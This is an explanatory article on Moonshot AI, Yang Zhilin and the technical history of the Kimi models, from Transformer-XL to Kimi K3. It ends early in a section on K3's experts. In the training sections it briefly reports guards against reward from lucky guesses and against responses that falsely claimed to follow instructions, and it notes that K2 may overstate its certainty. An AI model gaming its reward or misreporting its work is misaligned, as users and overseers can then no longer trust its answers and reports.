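# Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin and the Kimi models

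## Yang Zhilin, the founding of Moonshot and the bet on long context, 2023 to 2024

Moonshot AI (月之暗面, "the dark side of the moon") is an artificial-intelligence company in Beijing. The machine-learning researcher Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 with friends from Tsinghua University. It makes a chatbot and the language models behind it, both called Kimi. In its first two years, Moonshot competed mainly on how much text Kimi could take in at once. Since July 2025 it has published its main models for anyone to download, beginning with Kimi K2. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro that October.

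A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It predicts the next token from those before it, adds that token to the text and repeats. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The model's output also depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights are published for download under a licence. Training starts with a large body of general text, and post-training then shapes how the model behaves and which tasks it does well. Yang's stated aim in founding Moonshot was to build models that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

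### From Transformer-XL to a company

Yang entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermal engineering and switched to computer science. According to a September 2026 profile by Caixin Global, he graduated first in his class, then completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years, with internships at Google Brain and Meta. His two best-known papers date from 2019, the year he finished his doctorate. He and Zihang Dai share first authorship of both, and the earlier one deals with long context, the problem Moonshot later focused on.

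The transformer is the neural-network design used in almost all current language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer, each time mixing in information from earlier tokens. In 2018 researchers were training transformers on text chopped into segments of a few hundred characters, with no information passing from one segment to the next. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Transformer-XL* that such a model could never learn a connection longer than a segment. The first tokens of every segment also had almost no context, because the text was cut at a fixed length, often in mid-sentence.

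To fix this, they kept the hidden states of each finished segment in memory. While the model works through the next segment, each layer draws on the stored states as well as the new ones. Training treats the stored states as fixed. A state in the top layer draws on states one layer down in the previous segment, which had already drawn on states two layers down in the segment before that. The longest possible connection therefore grows with the number of layers times the segment length. Twelve layers and segments of 500 tokens would give a reach of about 6,000 tokens at most, though information may be lost over that distance.

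Reuse conflicted with the usual way of marking word order, because transformers restarted position numbers in every segment. In *Transformer-XL*, a post on Google's research blog, Yang and Le (2019) gave the example of two four-token segments, whose positions would run 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 when joined. The new design instead used the distance between two tokens. Its attention score, which sets how much one token draws on another, is the sum of four parts. The first measures how well the contents of the two tokens match, and the second measures how much weight the current token's content gives to that distance. The other two are learned biases towards certain contents and certain distances, and they are the same for every current token.

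By the team's measure, Transformer-XL learned dependencies 450% longer than an ordinary transformer did and 80% longer than recurrent networks, an older design that reads text step by step. It was also up to 1,800 times faster in evaluation than an ordinary transformer, which had to reprocess its whole window for each new prediction.

The second paper, *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), aimed to improve on BERT, Google's leading model for language understanding at the time. BERT learned by filling in masked words from the text on both sides. XLNet learned to predict the tokens of a passage in many different orders, so it also used the text on both sides but needed no masks. It incorporated Transformer-XL's stored segments and outperformed BERT on 20 tasks. Yang later came to think BERT was a dead end because, no matter how large it was, it could not write an article.

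While still a student, Yang had co-founded Recurrent AI, which sold AI tools to sales teams and, according to Caixin Global, raised nearly $100 million. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Yang concluded that good internet data, mature computing infrastructure and effective transformer training were finally all available. In early 2023 he and Zhang Yutao, another Recurrent AI co-founder, left to start Moonshot. Recurrent AI received a stake in the new company, but five Recurrent AI investors filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and Zhang had begun raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the waivers they needed. Press reports in July 2026 described a settlement, but two months later Caixin Global wrote that negotiations over equity were continuing.

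Sources disagree about when Moonshot was founded and who co-founded it. Most give the date as March 2023, the fiftieth anniversary of Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, Yang's favourite album and the origin of the company's Chinese name. The South China Morning Post gives April in *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion in funding round*. Every list of co-founders includes Zhou Xinyu, the guitarist in Yang's student rock band. Some add Wu Yuxin, and Caixin Global names Zhang, the chief technology officer. Moonshot had 40 employees when it raised $60 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $300 million.

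### Why Yang thought length mattered

Yang set three milestones on the way to AGI. The first was long context. The second was a multimodal world model that handles images, video and other data as well as text. The third was a general architecture that could keep improving itself without human input.

Yang made his fullest early case for long context in an interview with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication on technology and investment, around the beginning of 2024. "All problems are long-context problems", he said, and he described the history of the field in those terms. Word2vec, a method from a decade earlier, used about five words of context. Recurrent networks raised the effective length to about 20, their successors to dozens, transformers to several thousand, and the newest systems to several hundred thousand. Yang expected context length to keep growing exponentially, in something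 like a Moore's law, and said that today's problems would disappear at a billion tokens.

Yang also had two product arguments for long context. He expected large models to become a new kind of computer, and the memory of ordinary computers had grown by orders of magnitude over a few decades. He also thought an AI product's lasting value lies in personalisation. The usual way to adapt a model to a customer was finetuning, further training that changes its parameters. Yang predicted that finetuning might eventually vanish, because a model can adapt to a user without it if the user's whole history with the model fits in the context window and the model follows that history faithfully.

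The historical argument is weaker because models also gained parameters, data and computing power between word2vec and the transformer, so the effect of context length can't be separated from theirs. Yang called AI "fundamentally a pile of scaling laws", meaning that models improve steadily as all these factors increase. The personalisation argument depends on whether a model can use the text in its context window. Yang accepted this and said that length and accuracy had to improve together.

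Yang also did not think long context was enough. In the same interview he compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord, and said the next generation would have to unplug the data cord because good human text was running short. He guessed that by 2026 a model might use ten times as much computation generating its own training data as learning from it, which is the third milestone in more practical terms.

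### The price of a long input

Attention is the operation a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The standard form compares every token with every earlier one, so an input ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. An input of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million, and one of 10,000 needs about fifty million.

The total bill rises more slowly at first, because much of a model's work has nothing to do with comparing tokens. Engineers at Moonshot and Tsinghua set out the sum in a paper on Mooncake, the system that runs Kimi. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mooncake*, give the computation needed to read an input of n tokens as

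l × (a·n²·d + b·n·d²)

Here l is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and a and b are constants. The first term is the computation for attention, and the second is the computation for everything else. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the paper uses 80 for l, 8,192 for d, 4 for a and 22 for b. With those values, attention requires more computation than everything else above around 45,000 tokens. Increasing the length from 12,800 tokens to 128,000 multiplies the total computation by about 30.

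Long inputs also require a lot of memory. A model stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store is called the KV cache. With the same Llama design, it takes up roughly 330 kilobytes per token, so a single input of 128,000 tokens fills about 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of one Nvidia A800, the chip used in the paper's tests.

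Reading Yang's billion tokens once, with standard attention and a model of this size, would take about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations and leave about 330 terabytes of stored results. Yang estimated that training the best models of the day took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so one reading would take about a quarter as many operations as training a model at the bottom of that range. Handling inputs that long needs a more efficient kind of attention, which Moonshot later pursued with a method named Kimi Delta Attention.

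Mooncake made standard attention affordable at the context lengths Kimi actually offered. Like Transformer-XL, it stores earlier computations and reuses them. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it, so when two requests begin with the same text, such as a long report followed by different questions, Mooncake can reuse the stored results for that text without making the answers less accurate.

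Mooncake cuts the stored results into blocks, of 256 tokens in the tests, and labels each with a code computed from its content and everything before it. Matching codes reveal a shared opening. The blocks sit in the ordinary memory and solid-state drives of the whole cluster, where there is far more room than on the AI chips. A request then goes through four steps:

1. A central scheduler, Conductor, picks the machines for the job, and one of them loads whatever stored blocks match the request.
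2. That machine reads the rest of the input and stores the new results. A very long input gets split into chunks that several machines process at once.
3. The results stream to a second machine, layer by layer, while the reading is still going on.
4. The second machine writes the answer, one token at a time, alongside many other requests.

Reading and writing happen on separate machines because reading requires heavy computation while writing is limited by memory, and because on a shared machine one user's long document can delay another user's answer. Conductor considers queues as well as where blocks are stored, since copying blocks to another machine can be quicker than waiting for a busy one that already holds them. Popular blocks end up on many machines, and when space runs out the least recently used are deleted first. Fetching blocks is faster than recomputing them only if the network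 is fast enough. For a shared opening of 8,192 tokens on a machine with eight A800 chips, the network must carry about 6 gigabytes a second, which a modern data-centre network can do.

In a replay of real Kimi conversations, Mooncake served more requests within set time limits than vLLM, a widely used open-source system. The gain was 59% under the loosest limit and 498% under the strictest, a tenth of a second between tokens. On a second set of real requests, from tools and agents (models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools), the gain was only 22% to 64%. All these tests used a stand-in model with the Llama design. For the live service, Qin and colleagues cite Moonshot's own statistics, which show 115% more requests than the previous system on A800 chips and 107% more on the faster H800, with over 100 billion tokens a day in total. Adoption by other companies supports the claim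 that the design works. Moonshot and Tsinghua opened the code in November 2024, Alibaba and Ant adopted it, and the paper won a best-paper award in February 2025, according to slides in the archive of the IETF, the internet standards body.

Some of the replayed conversations used the long window, running to 128,000 tokens, but the average input was about 12,000.

### Kimi's rise and slide

Moonshot launched Kimi in October 2023 as a closed trial and opened it to the public on 16 November. Kimi accepted about 200,000 Chinese characters, or 128,000 tokens. The South China Morning Post, citing local press reports, said the model behind it had more than 100 billion parameters.

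The company advertised the context as "lossless". In the interview with Overseas Unicorn, Yang said this meant that Kimi stayed accurate at full length and could read a very long article, restore specific details from it and reason about them. One suggested use was screening 50 CVs against an employer's requirements. Yang said that Kimi did better than OpenAI's models in many specific scenarios. These are illustrations, not tests. A test would have to plant facts at different depths in long documents and count how many Kimi recovered, then count how many questions combining several of those facts it answered correctly. The Mooncake experiments do not provide such a test, because they timed a substitute model and did not grade Kimi's answers. Mooncake's reuse of stored results is lossless in a strict sense, but that only means Kimi answers as well as it would have without the reuse.

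In February 2024 Alibaba and the venture-capital firm HongShan led a $1 billion funding round in Moonshot at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, eight times that of the first round. Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion for a stake of about 36%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since $0.8 billion would buy 32% at that valuation.

In March 2024 Moonshot announced that Kimi could handle 2 million characters, ten times the earlier limit, and began a closed trial of the new version. Users rushed in, and a two-day outage began on 21 March. Moonshot apologised. The IETF slides credit Mooncake with handling that month's surge, which is a generous description. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the system, said that demand was growing far faster than the supply of chips and that adding machines on short notice was usually impossible, so the system had to turn some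 requests away.

Deciding when to refuse requests took some engineering. At first Mooncake could read a long document in full and only then find no machine free to write the answer, which wasted the work. The obvious fix, checking the writing machines before starting to read, made the load swing back and forth. When the writing machines were idle, the scheduler accepted many requests, which reached those machines together some time later. The scheduler then refused new requests while the reading machines stood empty. Qin and colleagues had it forecast the load at the time when reading would finish. In a replay of 23,000 real requests at double speed, refusals fell modestly, from 4,183 to 3,771 with the early check and to 3,589 with the forecast. By May Moonshot was selling priority access in six tiers, from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year.

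In August 2024 Tencent and Gaorong Capital joined a $300 million round that valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion. Moonshot raised more than $1.3 billion that year, with the investment firm Monolith and the social network Xiaohongshu also among the backers. The tracking service AICPB ranked Kimi third among Chinese chatbots by monthly users that August, and by November Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users. It is hard to tell how many came for the long context, because the company was also paying for advertising.

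By June 2025 Kimi had dropped to seventh. The rival Chinese lab DeepSeek had made striking advances at the start of that year, and according to Caixin Global, investors went back to asking about model quality instead of user growth. Moonshot cut its advertising and put its resources into Kimi K2.

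## From closed chatbot to open weights: K1.5, K2 and K2 Thinking, 2025

DeepSeek released R1, the model that turned investors' attention back to quality, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K1.5 the same day. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and both learned to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's o1 had pioneered the approach in 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, while Moonshot published a detailed report on K1.5 but did not release its weights. The blogger morluto wrote that R1 "largely overshadowed" K1.5.

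### Reasoning in one long answer

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did without three techniques that other approaches to reasoning had added to the model: Monte Carlo tree search, value functions and process reward models. Monte Carlo tree search tries many possible next steps, follows the promising branches and backs out of the bad ones. A value function is a second network that estimates how well a half-finished answer is likely to turn out. A process reward model scores each step of the working.

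They dropped the search tree because a long context gives the model room to search inside a single answer. A tree search consists of steps and judgements about those steps, and a model can write both as text. It can try an approach, identify a mistake and start again.

K1.5's training dropped the value function because it could penalise useful mistakes. If the model takes a flawed step halfway through a problem, an accurate value function gives that step a low score, so training discourages it. But if the model then finds its error and still reaches the right answer, it has practised correcting itself, which it will need to do on harder problems. K1.5's main reward depended only on the final answer, so a recovery counted as a success. A lucky guess would also count, so Du and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions and any problem whose answer the model could guess within eight tries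 without working through it.

For each problem the model writes several answers, and training minimises the average over those answers of

(r − r̄ − τ · log(p_new / p_old))²

Here r is the answer's score, and r̄ is the average score of the group. p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current model and its previous version write that answer, and τ is a constant that limits how far the model moves from the previous version. The expression is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ, so training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If two out of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so r − r̄ is +0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones.

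Answers could run to 128,000 tokens, and one long answer could delay a whole round of training. Du and colleagues therefore capped how much the model wrote per round, saved the unfinished answers and continued them in the next. Accuracy rose as answers grew longer, but the model also became more expensive to use. They added a length term to the reward. A correct answer gained up to 0.5 for being the shortest in its group and lost up to 0.5 for being the longest, while a wrong answer could lose reward for its length but not gain any. They also made a version that answers briefly, using methods such as averaging the weights of a long-answer model and a short-answer model.

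On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, Moonshot reported 77.5% for K1.5, compared with 74.4% for o1 and 60.8% for the brief version of K1.5. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, o1 scored higher than K1.5, with 67.2% to 62.5%.

### The turn to open weights

Moonshot began publishing weights within weeks, at first for smaller models. Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model made with researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, came out in February 2025. Moonshot released a model for text and images in April and a coding model built on Alibaba's Qwen in June. Kimi K2, released on 11 July, was the company's first flagship model that anyone could download.

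Moonshot AI offered two versions in its release post, *Kimi K2*. The base model was for researchers and developers who wanted full control over finetuning, and K2-Instruct was ready for chat and agent work. In the technical report, also titled *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were opening the weights to "spur further progress" on agents and to let others refine and deploy them. Neither document explains why Moonshot had changed its policy.

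Outside observers suggested commercial motives for releasing K2's weights. Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, pointed to competition with DeepSeek and the hope of wider adoption. *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights*, investor research from Sacra, describes the release as a defensive move, made because DeepSeek had changed what developers expected on price and openness and Chinese companies wanted models they could run on their own machines. The timing fits Kimi's fall in the rankings, but the motive remains an inference.

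K2 was open but hard to run. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the download at about 959 gigabytes and thought K2 might be the largest open-weight model yet. Holding the weights alone takes at least twelve AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The licence is the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, with one added condition. The clause, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that Moonshot may have worried about American companies using Chinese models without disclosing it. K3's licence later included payment terms as well as an attribution requirement.

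### A trillion parameters, about 3% in use

K2 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of a model into sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In all but one of K2's 61 layers, a small router scores 384 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One additional expert in each of these layers processes every token. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them per token, about 3.1%. The release post gives these figures as 1 trillion and 32 billion.

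The design follows DeepSeek-V3, with two main changes. The first raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384. In small trials, Bai and colleagues kept the number of active experts fixed and increased the total, which lowered the model's prediction error for the same computation. A model with eight times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given error as one with 48 times as many.

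The other change was to halve the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Heads work in parallel, each with its own way of comparing tokens. Doubling them reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but at 128,000 tokens it raised the computation needed to run the model by 83%. Because agents read long histories of their own actions, Moonshot decided that the gain didn't justify the extra computation. K2 launched with a context window of 128,000 tokens, no longer than the first Kimi's in 2023, and an update in September doubled it to 256,000.

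Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Good text was scarce, and one way the team tried to get more from each token was to have a language model rewrite reliable passages in different styles. An early version of K2 scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritings. For K2 itself, the team rewrote each large body of text at most twice. The rewriting was a modest form of the model-written training data that Yang had predicted.

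### Muon and QK-Clip

The team's other way to learn more from each token was to change the optimizer, the rule that turns errors in training into changes to the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object:

1. It adds the latest gradient, which shows how the error responds to each weight, to a fading sum of earlier gradients.
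2. It evens out the resulting matrix, as explained below.
3. It rescales the matrix to the typical size of an AdamW update.
4. It changes the weights accordingly and shrinks them slightly.

A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. A typical AdamW update has a few large singular values and many small ones, so most of the change goes into a few directions. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to make these values roughly equal. In their work on Moonlight, Moonshot and its partners found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW.

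Muon caused problems with attention in larger models. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a query, made from the current token with one set of weights, by a key, made from the earlier token with another set. An exponential function turns these scores into shares of attention, so a token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much attention. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that large usually cause sudden jumps in error and can ruin a training run.

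Bai and colleagues found the existing remedies inadequate. One caps the score after the multiplication, which lets the queries and keys keep growing underneath. Another normalises the queries and keys themselves, but K2 stores its keys in compressed form and never fully reconstructs them when running, so there is nothing to normalise. Their own remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys:

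1. During each training step, record the largest score S that each head produces.
2. Let Muon update the weights as usual.
3. If a head's S exceeds a threshold t, multiply both its query weights and its key weights by the square root of t/S.
4. Leave all other heads alone.

If S = 400 and t = 100, the threshold used for K2, then t/S is a quarter and its square root is a half. Halving both sets of weights halves the query and the key, so their product falls to a quarter and the score drops to 100. The clipping happens after the step, so it doesn't change that step's calculations.

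In K2, all heads share the part of each key that records the token's position, so shrinking it for one head would affect the other heads. QK-Clip therefore leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the head's query by the full t/S. In the example, that part of the query falls to a quarter, so its contribution to the score falls by the same factor as the rest.

The explanation for why Muon is more prone to the problem is still a hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates push in many directions equally, so they more often line up with directions in which the weights are already strong and strengthen them further. Attention then multiplies two of these weight matrices together, which compounds the growth.

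During K2's training, 12.7% of attention heads triggered QK-Clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, about 30% of the run. After that, every head's attention scores stayed below 100 and QK-Clip had no further effect. The team reported no spikes in error over the whole 15.5 trillion tokens, and its published curve is unsmoothed, though it omits the very beginning. In a small model, clipping made almost no difference to the error, even with a strict threshold of 30. The smooth run shows that the method works at this scale. Moonshot did not train a second K2 without QK-Clip, which would have cost as much as the first, so it is unknown how badly plain Muon would have done.

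### Teaching K2 to act

Ordinary text contains few examples of people using software tools to work through long tasks, so Moonshot created its own. Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, the code-sharing site, and used language models to invent over 20,000 more in fields from financial trading to robot control. They generated thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with a rubric listing what counts as success.

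Other models played users with different personalities and styles of talking. Software simulated the tools, keeping track of what earlier actions had changed and sometimes making an action fail. A judge model checked each attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot trained K2 only on the tens of thousands that succeeded. Kellogg (2025), discussing a blog post by one of K2's developers, took the aim to be a model that could work out how to use any set of tools.

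Simulated tools can behave differently from real ones, so for programming the team used real environments, with tasks from GitHub and tests that the finished code had to pass. More than 10,000 of these environments could run at once. The team also used them for reinforcement learning, alongside maths problems and logic puzzles with checkable answers. A judge model graded responses to instructions that code could not check, and a further check looked for responses in which the model falsely claimed to have followed the instructions.

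No test can settle whether an essay is good, so for tasks like this K2 wrote several responses and compared them in pairs itself. It used rubrics, some general and some written by people for particular tasks. The general ones favoured clarity, natural conversation and a neutral tone. Two strict rules forbade opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response was a good one. To keep K2's judgments accurate, Moonshot kept retraining it as a judge on tasks with checkable answers. This helps only to the extent that skill in judging proofs or programs carries over to judging prose, which the K2 report does not test separately.

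Bai and colleagues acknowledge that K2 may overstate its certainty, because the rules penalised disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded single, decisive answers.

### What K2 could do in July 2025

The table gives some of the scores Moonshot reported, in per cent. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so the comparison excludes some rivals' strongest modes.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
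|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software, one attempt) | 65.8 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| Tau2 telecom (customer service with tools) | 65.8 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| Tau2 retail | 70.6 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 74.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 75.1 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 31.0 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 42.3 |

K2 was well ahead of other open models at programming, but the report overstates its results in tool use. Bai and colleagues wrote that K2 substantially outperformed every rival on two sets of tests, Tau2 and ACEBench, but their own results put Claude Opus 4 ahead in two of the three Tau2 fields and GPT-4.1 ahead on ACEBench. K2 also did not lead at handling long inputs, the field where Kimi had made its name. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular items in a long input, it scored 55.0%, above DeepSeek-V3's 50.8%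 but below the other models with listed results, which scored between 66.9% and 81.7%.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, placed K2 "a few months behind the US frontier" in *Import AI 421*. Others compared the release with R1's, including Gibney (2025) in the *Nature* news item *'Another DeepSeek moment'* and the Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. The attention brought back an old problem. Moonshot admitted on Twitter that K2 was very slow, blamed heavy traffic and the model's size, and promised to buy more machines.

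### K2 Thinking and the $4.6 million figure

In November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which added the long reasoning that K2 lacked. The model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. It has the same trillion-parameter design as K2 and a context window of 256,000 tokens.

K2 Thinking generates so much text that speed matters. Much of the time is spent moving weights out of memory, so smaller weights mean faster answers. Moonshot stored weights as 4-bit integers, which can take only 16 different values. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so Moonshot used rounded weights during the last stage of training, while keeping and adjusting a precise copy. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, another DeepLearning.AI article, this roughly doubled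 the speed and cut the file to 594 gigabytes, small enough for eight 80-gigabyte chips. An optional "heavy" mode runs eight lines of reasoning at once and combines them, which takes eight times the computation.

Moonshot reported that K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 60.2% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. Both scores were higher than those it gave for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. K2 had scored 4.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam in July, but without tools or long reasoning, so the two results are not directly comparable. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking scored 71.3%, up from 65.8%. Willison quotes an outside test of tool use by the company Artificial Analysis, which measured 93% on Tau2 telecom, the highest score it had recorded for any model at the time.

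CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, about $1 million less than DeepSeek had reported for V3. The Decoder gave the same figure for K2. Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* that Yang, answering questions on Reddit, said the figure was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments.

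The $4.6 million figure is plausible for one successful run of K2's initial training, but it would leave little for the reinforcement learning, the trial models or the extra training behind K2 Thinking, and nothing for salaries. By a common rule, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot used Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, the training would take 2.1 million chip-hours and cost about $4.2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

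## Kimi K3, new money and the distillation dispute, 2026

K2 Thinking accepted only text and worked through a task one step at a time. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which also accepted images and video and could split a task among several agents.

Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The usual practice was to add images late in training and in high proportions. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), compares this with adding a lower proportion of images from the start, while keeping the total numbers of text and image tokens fixed. The model trained with 10% images from the start scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, against 39.0 for the one trained with 50% images over the last fifth of training, and it also scored slightly higher on text.

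K2.5 uses a coordinating model to split tasks among sub-agents. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and froze the sub-agents, because it is hard to tell which agent caused a failure. The reward included a bonus for starting sub-agents, since the coordinator otherwise tended to do everything itself. A second bonus, for jobs that sub-agents finished, discouraged it from starting agents with nothing useful to do. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, after which the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

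The training also limited how long a task could take, counting only the slowest branch at each stage. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, that stage counts as 31 steps, one for the coordinator and 30 for the slowest sub-agent. On broad web searches, the team finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right items it found with the share of its finds that were right, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

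### A memory that does not grow

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Its context window of just over a million tokens is eight times the first Kimi's, but smaller than that of a version Moonshot tried out in March 2024. That version took 2 million characters, or about 1.3 million tokens at Kimi's original conversion rate.

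K3 keeps standard attention, with its growing store of keys and values, in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Kimi's model card, and uses Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69. There, each attention head has a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, S, however long the input is. For each token the head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as usual. It also computes 128 retention rates, one for each row of the table, and a write strength β between 0 and 1. It then takes four steps:

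1. Multiply each row of S by its retention rate, so that old content fades.
2. Look up what the table now returns for the new key: r = Sᵀk.
3. Correct the table towards the new value: S becomes S + β·k(v − r)ᵀ.
4. Read the table with the query: the output is Sᵀq.

Suppose the table returns 10 for some key, and a later token has the value 4 for the same key. With all retention rates at 0.9, the stored 10 first fades to 9. If β is 1, the head replaces the 9 and the table returns 4. If β is 0.5, the table moves halfway from 9 to 4 and returns 6.5. A memory that only added new values to old ones would return 14.

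*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter codepointer, calculates the saving. The 24 standard layers store 27,648 bytes per token, whereas 93 such layers would store 107,136. At the full million tokens, the standard layers need about 29 gigabytes instead of 112, and the fixed tables add about 0.2 gigabytes, for a net saving of 74%. For inputs under about 2,900 tokens, the fixed tables take up more space than they save. The standard layers also store keys and values in a compressed form that DeepSeek invented. Using fewer standard layers and compressing their keys and values together reduce K3's storage per token to about a twelfth of what the Llama design in the Mooncake tests needed.

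The table has a fixed size, so once an input passes 128 tokens, some keys must overlap and the table can no longer return one token's value without mixing in others. K3 therefore keeps some standard attention. Moonshot chose the ratio of Kimi Delta layers to standard layers in October 2025 with a smaller model, described in *Kimi Linear*. It compared versions by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A ratio of three to one scored 5.65 on held-out text, against 5.77 for standard attention throughout and 5.82 for fifteen to one. An even split scored 5.66 but took more computation to run. The differences are small and come from a trial with 653 million active parameters and inputs of about 4,000 tokens. Moonshot also trained a 48-billion-parameter version on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the hybrid again beat standard attention, including on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

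K3 has no position numbers. Transformer-XL encoded the distance between tokens, but in K3 the fading of older content indicates distance instead. The context window can therefore grow without anyone readjusting a position scheme.

One change since *Kimi Linear* is purely for speed. The chips process 16 tokens at a time, and the calculation divides by the product of their retention rates. In the older model, that product could be so close to zero that the result overflowed the chip's 16-bit number format, so part of the work had to run on a slower path. K3 keeps every rate above e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, this lets all the work run on the chip's fast matrix units.

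The design complicates Mooncake's reuse of stored results. A Kimi Delta table blends everything read so far, so the system can reuse it only from a point where it saved a copy, usually the end of a conversation turn. Kimi's launch post (2026) reports that over 90% of input in coding work still comes from the store. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for stored input, $3 for new input and $15 for output. With 90% of input stored, a million input tokens cost a programmer about 57 cents.

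### Reading back through the layers

In an ordinary transformer each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads the total. Every earlier layer counts equally, and the total keeps growing, so by layer 90 the contribution of any one layer is faint. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the total with a weighted average. In outline, layer l receives

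Σ aᵢ·oᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(w·oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·oⱼ)

Here oᵢ is the output of earlier layer i, and w is a list of numbers that layer l learns in training. If three earlier layers score 2, 0 and 0, they get weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The scores depend on the outputs, so the same layer can weight earlier layers differently for different tokens.

Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so K3 groups its layers into seven blocks of twelve and a last block of nine, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling. K3 adds up the outputs within a block in the standard way and applies the weighting between blocks. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, and describes the gain as small but consistent.

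The best outside evidence for both mechanisms comes from the Russian company Yandex. Its *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that combines Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals and the Muon optimizer. Yandex compared designs by training each on 2 trillion tokens and measured gains from both Moonshot mechanisms.

### The 2.5-fold gain

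K3's third change is to its mixture of experts. Each layer sends a token to 16 of its 896 experts, plus two separate experts that process every token. The 896 work on a version of the token compressed to half its original width, which halves the traffic between chips.

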